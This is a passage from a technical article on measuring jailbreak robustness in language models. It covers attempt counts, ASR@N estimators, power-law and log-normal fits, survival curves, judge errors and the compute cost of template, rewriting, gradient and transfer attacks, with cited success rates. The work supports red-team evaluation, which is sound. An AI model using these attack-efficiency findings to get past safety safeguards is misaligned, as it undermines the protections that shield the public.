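We can see why by sorting the hard requests into groups by p. One group has p between 0.001 and 0.01, the next has p between 0.0001 and 0.001, and so on. With α = 0.4, each group contains about 40% as many requests as the one before (10^-0.4 ≈ 0.4), but each request takes ten times as many attempts. So each group adds about four times as much to the average as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

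At α = 1 the groups all add the same amount, which is still too much for a finite total. Only when α is above 1 do the additions shrink. The average is then

(α + β − 1)/(α − 1)

On a real list where no request has p = 0, the average is finite. "Infinite" means that the average tends to keep growing as testers add requests. With α = 0.4, making a list ten times as long typically makes its hardest request take about 300 times as many attempts, and the average rises about thirtyfold. Two teams that test the same model with lists of 100 and 1,000 similar requests could therefore report averages that differ by a factor of thirty, even if neither made a mistake.

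Feng and colleagues fitted the Beta distribution to 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The fitted α was below 1 in ten of them, and as low as 0.15. The attacks were random text changes, a trained generator of text to append to the request, and an automated rewriter. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old.

Both exceptions were for the trained generator against Llama. One had α = 1.01 and β = 0.77, which gives an average of 78 attempts even though the attack succeeds on the first attempt for 57% of requests. If α were 1.02, the average would be about 40, and if it were 0.99, the average would be infinite. No realistic test can measure α precisely enough to distinguish these values.

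### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A model of p is useful if it can predict the result of a much longer attack. To check this, Feng and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and made 10,000 attempts on each request for every combination. They then predicted ASR@1,000 using only a sample of 100 of those attempts per request.

Their best method measures ASR@n directly, at n = 100 in this case, estimates α from the number of successes on each request, and extends the curve along the power law:

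ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

The power law had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true p and applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, under one of the judges, the true ASR@1,000 was 92.6%. The power law predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

The simpler method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Many such requests have a per-attempt success probability p of around 0.001 and produce a success within the next 900 attempts.

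The Beta distribution was a good statistical fit for nine of the 12 combinations. The other three were borderline or had more requests near p = 0 or p = 1 than the distribution predicts. The remaining errors tended to be underestimates, the largest being 82.5% against a true 88.6%, so a defender should treat the predictions as slightly optimistic.

Turning the formula around gives the number of attempts needed to break a chosen share τ of requests:

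N_τ ≈ n·((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the worked example, the model still refuses 26.4% of requests after 100 attempts. To reduce this to 5%, the attacker needs about 100 × 5.28^2.5, or 6,400, attempts. The exact figure is 6,600.

Feng and colleagues tested this formula on three combinations, using 200 attempts per request to predict N_95%. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the largest true value is only about 2.4 times the 200 attempts used, so the test gives little evidence about the accuracy of predictions in the thousands.

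In the formula, a smaller α makes the exponent 1/α larger, which raises N_τ for a given starting point. This contradicts the paper's remark that a small α means risk grows quickly and a high target takes surprisingly few attempts. Attacks with a small α may break many requests early, but they then make slow progress on the rest.

### Does the power law last?

Whether the average is really infinite depends on requests that almost never succeed, and researchers disagree about how many of those there are.

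Hughes and colleagues first observed the power law in data, finding that −log(ASR@N) fell roughly in proportion to N^−b over several orders of magnitude. When ASR@N is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the share of failures, so their finding agrees with the later formula from the Beta distribution. Using data up to 1,000 attempts, they predicted success rates at 10,000 attempts for text prompts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

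Even their data didn't fit a power law perfectly. The curve for GPT-4o bent downwards, meaning failures became rarer faster than a power law predicts. Their predictions were also consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a curve that can bend. In their formula the share of failures after k attempts is proportional to

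k^−ν·e^(−μk)

The first factor is a power law like the one above. The second is exponential and dominates once k is well above 1/μ. The value of μ depends on the safest request on the list. It is positive if even that request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely.

In their experiments, the attacker's failure rate followed a power law under plain repeated sampling. When they added text optimized to break the model, the failure rate on the small model Llama 3.2 3B fell much faster with more attempts, as the exponential factor predicts. On a stronger OpenAI model, it stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

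Biroli disputes both the power law and the switch. In his model, p has a log-normal distribution over the requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very hard requests become rare faster than under any power law, so on a chart with logarithmic axes, the curve of failures keeps getting steeper instead of becoming a straight line.

His measurements support this. For Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the slope was 0.49 at 100 attempts, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Under a Beta distribution the slope is about α·N/(α + β + N), which levels off at α once N is well above β. With a β of about 16, the largest that Feng and colleagues fitted, the slope would hardly change after 300 attempts.

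He also fitted each curve to at most 100 prompt variants per request and used it to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. Across two models and three ways of judging, the log-normal law was off on average by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, the Beta distribution by 1.25 to 1.95, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20.

This is consistent with the small errors in Feng and colleagues' test. A prediction that 2% of requests survive when 1% actually do is off by only one percentage point, but by a factor of two. That error is minor for someone who wants to know ASR@1,000, but not for someone estimating an average that depends mostly on the surviving requests.

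Biroli attributes the switch to an exponential curve to small test sets. In the two-group example, once the attacker has succeeded on the easy requests, the rest of the curve is an ordinary exponential with p = 0.001. The same happens on any finite list when only the hardest request is left. With 400 requests and a lenient judge, his smallest model's curve switched after roughly 100 attempts, but with a stricter judge it had not switched after 10,000. When he drew random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets switched earlier.

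A faulty judge can also create the minimum chance of success that the exponential curve requires. Among the 20 hardest requests in that experiment, almost all the successes reported were false, and the lenient judge wrongly counted about 1.4% of responses as successes. At that rate, a request that the model always refuses has a 76% chance of being counted as a success at least once in 100 attempts.

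Halder and colleagues may still be right. Biroli says only that the switch in the data is consistent with a small test set, and he tested random noise and random text changes, not the optimized text that produced the switch in their experiments. His models were also fairly small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Other proposals include a curve in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* that approaches a ceiling exponentially as the attacker uses more compute.

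The competing assumptions have very different consequences for the average.

| Assumption about the hardest requests | Average number of attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Density near p = 0 follows a power law with α ≤ 1 | Infinite |
| Density near p = 0 follows a power law with α > 1 | Finite, but very sensitive to α when α is close to 1 |
| No request has p below a fixed minimum | Finite, and at most 1 divided by the minimum |
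| p is log-normal | Finite |
| Some requests never succeed | Infinite |

### Averages under the log-normal law

Even when the average is finite, it can be far from the number of attempts a typical request takes. If −ln p is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median request takes e^μ attempts on average. The average over all requests is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is larger by a factor that grows very quickly with σ.

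The table applies these formulas to Biroli's fitted values. He adjusted the attack's strength separately for each model, so the rows don't rank the models by safety.

| Model and judge | Attempts for the middle request | Average over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lenient judge | 16 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, lenient judge | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, lenient judge | 22 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stricter judge | 690 | 1,340 |
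| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges must agree | 1,920 | 5,100 |

The median request takes about the same effort on Llama and Gemma, but Llama's average is more than three times as high because p varies much more between requests. In the last three rows, which describe the same model and attack, requiring both judges to agree multiplies the average by about 200.

The average also depends on how testers handle requests they barely managed to break. The Llama figures include all 100 requests. An alternative fit leaves out 20 of them, mostly because they had too few successes to analyze individually, and this lowers the average from 93 to about 20. The figure for the median request falls only from 16 to 8.

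### Choosing between the mean and N_τ

The average number of attempts over requests is the right measure for an attacker who must succeed on every request and will never give up. Few attackers fit that description, and testers usually can't measure the average, because a power law and a log-normal law can fit the first few hundred attempts almost equally well even when the power law implies an infinite average and the log-normal a finite one.

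N_τ avoids this problem as long as τ is no higher than the share of requests that the test broke. In the worked example, 100 attempts per request break 74% of the list, so a tester can read N_50% = 18 directly from the results. It would still be 18 if the unbroken requests were a thousand times harder. Bonneau used partial measures for passwords for the same reason.

Beyond the tested range, N_τ also depends on the assumed curve. In the same example, the estimate of N_95% is 6,400 attempts if α is 0.40, but 4,000 if it is 0.45 and 11,600 if it is 0.35. A log-normal law would give a different figure. Such an estimate should be reported with the number of attempts per request in the test and the curve used to extrapolate.

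A report that needs an average, for example to calculate the cost of a test, can use a capped average, which is always finite. The report must state the cap, because changing the cap alone moves the average in the worked example from 40 to 702. It should also give the share of requests broken, because a low capped average can mean either that most requests were broken in few attempts or that the tester stopped early.

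N_τ leaves out the hardest requests, which may matter most. If half of a list concerns minor harms that the model barely resists, N_50% doesn't measure how well the model resists the other half. Separate figures for each type of harm help, but requests of the same type still vary. When Biroli tested 200 HarmBench requests in six categories under the lenient judge, the typical attempt count ranged from about 13 to 45 between categories, but about three quarters of the variance in −ln p was between requests in the same category. An average for a single type of harm can therefore mislead in the same way as an average for the whole list.

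## Estimating the count from a limited test

Testers have to estimate p from a list of successes and failures for each request. The list ends when the time or money for testing runs out. The attempt count they report depends on how they treat requests that hadn't succeeded by then, and on how often the judge was wrong.

### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses the requests, because the result applies only to those requests and similar ones. The tester then fixes everything that affects p, including the attack, filters, temperature and judge, and sets a limit of M attempts per request. The tester makes all M attempts on every request, even after a success, and saves each prompt, response and verdict in order. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also keeping failed calls and retries, and separately counting any calls to other models that write prompts or judge responses.

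More attempts per request let the tester estimate ASR@N for larger N, but they don't make up for having too few requests. With 100 requests, an ASR@N of 40% can have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points however many attempts the tester makes on each, because the result depends on which requests are in the test.

### From stored attempts to ASR@N

Suppose k of the M stored attempts on a request succeeded. To estimate how an attacker with only N attempts would have done, imagine picking N of the M at random. There are C(M, N) ways to do this, and C(M − k, N) of them contain only failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore

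1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N)

Suppose 3 of 100 attempts at a request succeed, and N = 10. If ten of those attempts are chosen at random, the chance that all three successes fall outside the ten is (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) = 72.7%, so the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 27.3%. Zhang and colleagues average this estimate over all requests to get ASR@N.

A tester could instead put the observed rate of 3% into 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives 26.3%. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, and the error grows with N. For a request with one success in 100 attempts, it gives 63% at N = 100. The exact formula is right on average for any N up to M, if the attempts are independent and have the same p.

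The stored attempts also give an expected position for the first success. The k successes split the M − k failures into k + 1 groups, one of which comes before the first success. In a random order, all the groups have the same average size, (M − k)/(k + 1). The first success comes immediately after the first group, so its expected position is

(M − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (M + 1)/(k + 1)

For 3 successes in 100 attempts, this is 101/4, or about 25, while an estimate of 1/p would be about 33. The formula is an average over possible orderings of attempts that are known to include a success, so in a test of 100 attempts it never exceeds 50.5 for a broken request. A request with p = 0.001 that happens to succeed once gets 50.5, although an attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average. To estimate 1/p for a particular request, a tester can keep going until a fixed number of successes, such as five,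 and divide the number of attempts by five. On average, this gives exactly 1/p.

The table applies both formulas to an invented test of five requests.

| Successes in 100 attempts | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 | Expected position of first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40% | 99.6% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3% | 27.3% | 87.9% | 25.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.5 |
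| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Over 100 |
| Average | 10.8% | 40.8% | 67.6% | Unknown |

Calculating ASR@N for every N shows that it first reaches 50% at N = 18, so N_50% is 18.

### Requests that never succeed

The last request in the table is a censored result. Its first success might come on attempt 101, on attempt one million or never.

Leaving out unbroken requests makes the count too low. The four broken requests have an average position of 21.8. Counting the unbroken request as 100 attempts raises the average over all five to 37.5. This is a capped average, with a cap of 100.

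Leaving out unbroken requests can even make a safety improvement look like a setback. Suppose the developer strengthens the model so that the requests with three successes and one success now have none. The average over broken requests falls from 21.8 to 5.8, as if the model had become easier to break, while the capped average rises from 37.5 to 62.3. For the same reason, a median over broken requests, such as the one Zhang and colleagues report, is meaningful only alongside the share of requests broken.

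If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p is above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n straight failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, and that the average number of attempts needed for a success is at least about n/3.

After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate per attempt is 3%, and the lower limit on the expected number of attempts is 33. Showing that a request takes at least 1,000 attempts on average requires about 3,000 attempts without a success.

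Testers can pool the failures from several requests, but the limit then applies to the average p. If 50 requests each fail on all 100 attempts, the average p is below 0.06% with 95% confidence, and the average number of attempts needed per request is at least about 1,700. One of the 50 could still have a p of nearly 3%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes how to calculate a lower bound on the number of attempts before a new prompt produces its first unsafe response. It uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times and censored results. This is difficult because tests often stop far too early. If an unsafe response has a probability of one in a million and the tester samples ten responses, the chance of seeing one is 1 in 100,000.

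### Survival curves

Medical researchers use survival curves to show what share of patients are still alive after a given time, even when some patients leave the study early. For jailbreaks, the curve shows the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, which is 1 − ASR@N. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, takes the requests still under test at each attempt, calculates the share that survive it, and multiplies these shares together.

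Suppose 20 of 100 requests succeed on the first attempt and the model refuses the other 80%. The provider then suspends the account used for ten of the refused requests, which leaves 70 to try again. If seven of these succeed on the second attempt, the model refuses 90% of them. The estimated share refused both times is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so ASR@2 is 28%. Counting the ten lost requests as refusals would give 27%, and leaving them out would give 30%. The method assumes that the lost requests were no easier or harder than the other 70.

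If every test runs to the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the observed share of requests still unbroken after each attempt. It doesn't require a constant per-attempt success probability p, so it also works for attackers who change their approach after each failure.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used survival curves to test AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. The test had 176 prompts, made from 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. For each prompt, one language model planned up to ten strategies that divided the task into steps. A second model pursued each strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns with the agent, while two judge programs checked for refusals and completed steps. A strategy succeeded if the agent completed every step, and testing on that prompt stopped after the first success.

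Each attempt in this experiment is a whole strategy. Ten failed strategies can involve 100 messages, so these counts aren't comparable with counts of single prompts.

The table gives the English-language results for five models from 2025. The score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, with 100 as the maximum.

| Model | Score with one direct prompt | Best score within ten strategies | Prompts with a successful strategy |
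| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 35 | 73 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 62 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 51 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24 | 34 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 29% |

With one direct prompt, Gemini 3 Flash looks the least safe of the five models, but Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse against a persistent attacker. The scores don't separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of using a different attack. Most of the increase came early, since a limit of five strategies gave scores only 9.4% lower on average than a limit of ten.

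Talokar and colleagues summarize each curve in a single number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. For a limit of S strategies, it is

RMJD = ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@S

A higher RMJD means more prompts succeed or they succeed sooner. Suppose two models both have an ASR@10 of 50%. The first model fails on 30% of prompts at the first strategy, another 20% at the second, and none after that. The second model fails on a further 5% of prompts at each of the ten strategies. Their RMJD figures are 4.8 and 2.75 respectively, so RMJD distinguishes two models that have the same ASR@10.

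The capped average number of attempts equals S − RMJD + ASR@S. For these two models, this gives 5.7 and 7.75 strategies. The capped average is probably easier for most readers to understand than RMJD, but both depend on the limit and must be reported with it. In the experiment, RMJD ranked the five models in the same order as the scores.

The researchers also compared languages by hazard, the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all earlier ones failed. Compared with English, the hazard was 26 to 56% lower in Telugu for Qwen3-Next and 18 to 108% higher in Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any of the six other languages. Counting a success in any of the seven languages raised the share of prompts that broke GPT-5.1 from 44% to 77%, but some of this increase comes from the extra attempts, since seven languages allow up to 70 strategies instead of ten.

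### Uncertainty

Talokar and colleagues calculated the margins of error for the curves as if the 176 prompts were independent, but the prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks. If the versions of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the true uncertainty is larger.

Zhang and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of artificial data sets drawn from the real one. They redraw both the requests and the number of successes on each request. In one experiment, 67 of 100 requests succeeded within 100 attempts, and the 95% interval was 51 to 70.

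The interval extends much further down than up, probably because of requests with very few successes. A request with one success in 100 attempts loses that success in about 37% of the redraws, but a request with no successes can never gain one. The upper end of such an interval is therefore less trustworthy than the lower end.

Repeating the whole test is a more direct check. In another of their experiments, 22 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 15 requests. A second run succeeded on only eight requests. When so few attempts succeed, ASR@100 can nearly halve between runs even though the per-attempt success rate barely changes.

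### False successes

A judge with a false-positive rate of f wrongly counts a share f of harmless responses as successes. If its mistakes are independent, a request that the model always refuses has this chance of producing at least one false success in N attempts:

1 − (1 − f)^N

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with f = 1% and 50 attempts per request, the judge would report success on about 39.5% of requests even if the model refused every time.

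In a test with 1,000 attempts per request, f would have to be below about 1 in 20,000 to keep false successes to 5% of requests. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a low rate would require the judge to label about 60,000 harmless responses without a mistake. Having people check the reported successes is much easier, because one confirmed success is enough to count a request as broken.

False positives matter most when p is small. Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, and the judge correctly flags 90% of real successes but has a false positive rate f of 1%. It will flag about 1.1% of attempts as successes, and more than nine in ten of those flags will be wrong. The estimated average would be about 92 attempts, when the true average is 1,000.

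Zhang and colleagues used two programs to judge the same 310,000 responses. One checked whether the model had completed the harmful task, and the other was a general-purpose filter for harmful content. They agreed on 87.6% of responses, but the gap between the success rates they produced grew much larger over repeated attempts. In the most extreme case, the success rate of a single attempt was 1.9% according to the first program and about 18% according to the filter, and ASR@100 was 41% and 99%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues explain that the defense being tested had paraphrased the requests, and that the filter reacted to responses that repeated the harmful intent.

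Technical faults can produce the opposite error. The evaluation software that Zhang and colleagues used records a response as safe if the call to the judge fails, so an outage makes the model look more robust. They accept a result only if the software has evaluated all 10,000 responses and reports no errors.

### Attempts that are copies

The formulas also assume that each attempt is a new one. This assumption failed when Zhang and colleagues got 100 identical responses from a fixed prompt. To detect this fault, they divide the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then take the median over all requests. After they corrected the fault, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low median is worth investigating but doesn't always mean something is wrong, because a filter that works well may return the same refusal every time.

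A test can collect many different responses and still use too few prompts. Suppose a tester sends each of five random rewordings 20 times and sees no success. If a given rewording either always works or never does, the 100 responses count as only five attempts. The 95% upper limit on the share of rewordings that work is then 45%, compared with 3% if each response had come from a new random rewording.

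### Stopping at the first success

Many testers save money by ending the attempts on a request once the judge reports a success. They can still draw a survival curve, but they can't use the formulas for stored attempts, which require all M results.

Early stopping also gives the judge's mistakes more influence. Suppose that p is 0.5%, that f is 1%, and that the judge recognizes every real success. About two thirds of the first reported successes will then be false. If reviewers later reject these, the tester has no valid result for those requests, because testing stopped where a real attacker would have continued. Counting the requests as refused up to the full limit makes the model look too safe. The tester should resume the attempts or treat each request as censored at the point where its test stopped.

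Stopping also affects comparisons between judges. If one judge decides when to stop, a second judge assesses only the responses produced up to that point, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this can change the second judge's result. They recommend that the program guiding an attack should not also make the final assessment.

### A benchmark with three judges

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by testing eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the same 50 harmful requests. They used the refusal-phrase check and the language-model score from their Llama 2 test, and added a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses.

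The table gives the average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for the plain requests.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Automated rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| None | 13% | 1% | 8% |

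Translation ranked first among the eight attacks when scored by the refusal-phrase check or the classifier, and last when scored by the language model. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to translated requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The classifier wasn't more lenient than the language model on every attack, since it found no successes for the fictional scenarios.

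The same language model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged whether they succeeded. It reported a 100% success rate on Vicuna, compared with 18% from the classifier. Using the same model for both tasks may have inflated the result, but the study didn't test this.

The number of attempts mattered too. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack first had five separate searches of up to five rewrites each, while the fictional scenario had one response. According to the language-model judge, rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional scenario 32%. The researchers then cut rewriting to one search and asked for five responses to the fictional scenario, so that both had at most five attempts. Rewriting's success rate fell to 16%, and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. Because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, the experiment can't show how much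 of the change came from the number of attempts alone.

When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2-7B 100 times, the classifier reported success on 80% of requests, while the other two judges reported 100% and 50%. The researchers therefore recommend comparing any attack with the plain request repeated the same number of times. An attack with five attempts may beat a single plain request only because it has four more chances.

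The researchers tested small models and ran the main experiment once, and nobody has checked the language-model judge against independent human labels. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge and attempt limit can reverse a ranking of attacks, but it is weak evidence about which attack is strongest.

### Forecasting rare successes

Estimating p by repeated attempts becomes impractical when p is very small. Showing that p is below one in a million for a single request takes about three million attempts without a success.

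*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to forecast how effective the best prompt in a much larger set will be. Each prompt has its own p, and the largest p tends to rise as the attacker tries more prompts. The method comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from a few decades of records.

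The method assumes that −log p for the most effective 1 in n prompts falls as a power of n. Suppose it halves each time n grows tenfold. If the best of 10 prompts has p = 10^−8 and the best of 100 has p = 10^−4, the best of 1,000 should have p of about 10^−2 and the best of 10,000 about 10^−1. An attacker who has found the best of 10,000 needs about ten attempts with it on average. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten largest values in their sample.

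Evaluators could estimate even a tiny p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, without waiting for a success. They can use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence word for word. This gives only a lower limit on p, because the model could convey the same information in many other ways.

The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four older Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. A forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

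In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 full responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. These values of p were large enough to measure by sampling, so the result is weaker evidence about extremely rare successes.

The simpler method assumed that −log p is log-normal. Its poor results don't contradict Biroli's log-normal law, in which p itself is log-normal. Biroli's law also describes the requests that are hardest to break, while Jones and colleagues forecast the prompts that work best.

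An error by a factor of 50 is too large for a precise attempt count, but a developer can still use the forecasts to see when a prompt with a high p is likely to appear among the next 100,000. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from refusals or invents a new kind of attack.

### Searching for unlikely responses

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses directly. Their program first samples a few ordinary responses to a prompt. If none is harmful, it explores less likely continuations, starting with those that a scoring program rates most promising. It ignores any response whose probability is below a threshold. Longer responses tend to be less probable, so the threshold is a fraction, usually 1/10,000, of the average probability of a response of the same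 length.

They gave the program 90 harmful prompts and up to 25 minutes for each.

| Model | Found a harmful response | Finished without finding one | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 93% | 1% |

This threshold is relative, so it doesn't show that the harmful responses Lin and colleagues found could appear once in every 10,000 generations, as they claim. If the average probability of a 100-token response is 10^−20, the program accepts a harmful response whose probability is only 10^−24.

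The opposite problem arises when the search finds nothing, because the per-attempt success probability p is the total probability of all harmful responses, and a huge number of very unlikely ones can add up. In the same example, 10^22 harmful responses with a probability of 10^−25 each would all be below the threshold, but together they would give a p of 0.1%.

The Llama 2 results suggest that this matters. The search found a harmful response for only 6% of prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from the same model to roughly half of their requests by asking each one 100 times. The two studies used different requests, judges and temperatures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a failed search is not good evidence that an attacker would need many attempts.

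Importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues suggest for future work, could turn a search into an estimate of p. The tester samples from a modified version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Dell'Amico and Filippone's method for passwords uses the same kind of correction. If half the modified model's responses are harmful and their average weight is two in a million, p is one in a million. A few thousand responses might be enough to estimate this if the weights don't vary too much. The tester needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the method is mainly useful to developers and people who test open models.

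## What attempts cost in computing, money and expert time

Two attacks can both succeed on the tenth attempt but take very different amounts of effort. One may put a request into ten ready-made templates, while the other tests over a hundred candidate prompts before each attempt. To judge whether an attack is worth the effort, we need to know what each attempt requires as well as how many attempts it takes. Researchers have measured the computing, money and expert hours that attempts require.

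### Computing per attempt

Ehghaghi and colleagues, who brought the work factor into jailbreak testing, count floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Running a language model takes about 2·N·L of them, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and L is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 200 tokens uses about 3.2 trillion operations, or 3.2 TFLOPs.

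The comparison covered three kinds of attack. The template attack puts the request into a randomly chosen template. The rewriting attack has a second language model reword the prompt after each reply. The gradient attack uses the target model's internal calculations to choose text to add to the request, so the attacker needs a copy of the target model.

| Attack | What one attempt requires |
| --- | --- |
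| Template | The target's reply and the judge's verdict |
| Rewriting | The same, plus one run of the rewriting model |
| Gradient | The target's reply and the judge's verdict, plus 128 trial runs of the target and a calculation that costs about as much as three more |

Ten attempts with the gradient attack therefore include 1,280 trial runs that an ordinary attempt count leaves out.

The researchers allowed up to ten attempts per request and stopped at the first success. Their risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken against the average computing used per request. They summarize each curve by the average computing used when the share first reaches 50%. This measure is Bonneau's α-guesswork with operations in place of guesses. The average includes requests that weren't broken, so the computing used per success is up to twice as high.

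The study tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 HarmBench requests and ran each test ten times. The table gives results for seven of the models. Each cell shows the share of requests broken within ten attempts, then the TFLOPs needed to reach 50%.

| Model | Template | Rewriting | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B, before any alignment training | 100%; 9 | 100%; 11 | 100%; 59 |
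| Tulu 3 8B, after the first training stage | 50%; 52 | 42%; not reached | 31%; not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the last stage | 90%; 26 | 79%; 72 | 54%; 504 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%; 8 | 99%; 16 | 99%; 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%; 23 | 97%; 39 | 73%; 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86%; 21 | 98%; 31 | 36%; not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83%; 25 | 75%; 45 | 67%; 189 |

On the untrained Tulu model, all three attacks succeeded on every request, but the gradient attack used over six times as much computing as the template attack to reach 50% success. An attacker who has both would have no reason to use the gradient attack on this model.

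Model size affected the gradient attack much more than the template attack. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one raised the computing needed by a factor of 20 for the gradient attack and 2.8 for the template attack. But by the researchers' formula, each gradient attempt takes about five times as much computing on the larger model, so only the remaining factor of about four comes from needing more attempts.

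Extra safety training made the rewriting attack on Qwen3 4B less successful and more expensive, but it made the gradient attack much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the results differed because the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds text unlike anything in that training. The cost of the template attack on this model differed about fivefold between requests for harassment and for help with cybercrime.

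The absolute figures may be unreliable. The paper gives the judge's average input as about 2,000 tokens. At that length, one verdict from an 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, but several totals in the table are below 12. The lowest totals fit lengths about a quarter of those reported, perhaps because the reported lengths are in characters instead of tokens. Comparisons between attacks hold either way, because all the lengths seem to be off by about the same factor.

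The judge also accounts for nearly all the computing in a template attempt on the smallest model. An attacker who reads the replies would not need a judge.

All these attacks take little computing time. Testing 200 requests with the gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request. The other two attacks took at most about 18 seconds per request.

A transfer attack doesn't require a copy of the target model. In a test on Qwen3 8B, text prepared with a gradient attack on another model succeeded on 15% of requests within ten attempts. That other model is Qwen2.5 0.5B in the paper's results but an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model in its description of the method, so it is unclear how much computing was needed to prepare the text.

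Operations are a good unit for open models because they don't depend on the hardware or the price of electricity. With a commercial model, an outsider usually doesn't know the number of parameters and pays by the token, so money is the more practical unit.

### A price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published prices for jailbreaking four leading commercial models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

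The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) assembled another 500 by hand. None of the variants adapted to the target's replies.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. To avoid this, the researchers used three stages, with a separate result for each variant, model and domain:

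1. They tried the variant on eight requests from the domain and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if at least half succeeded.
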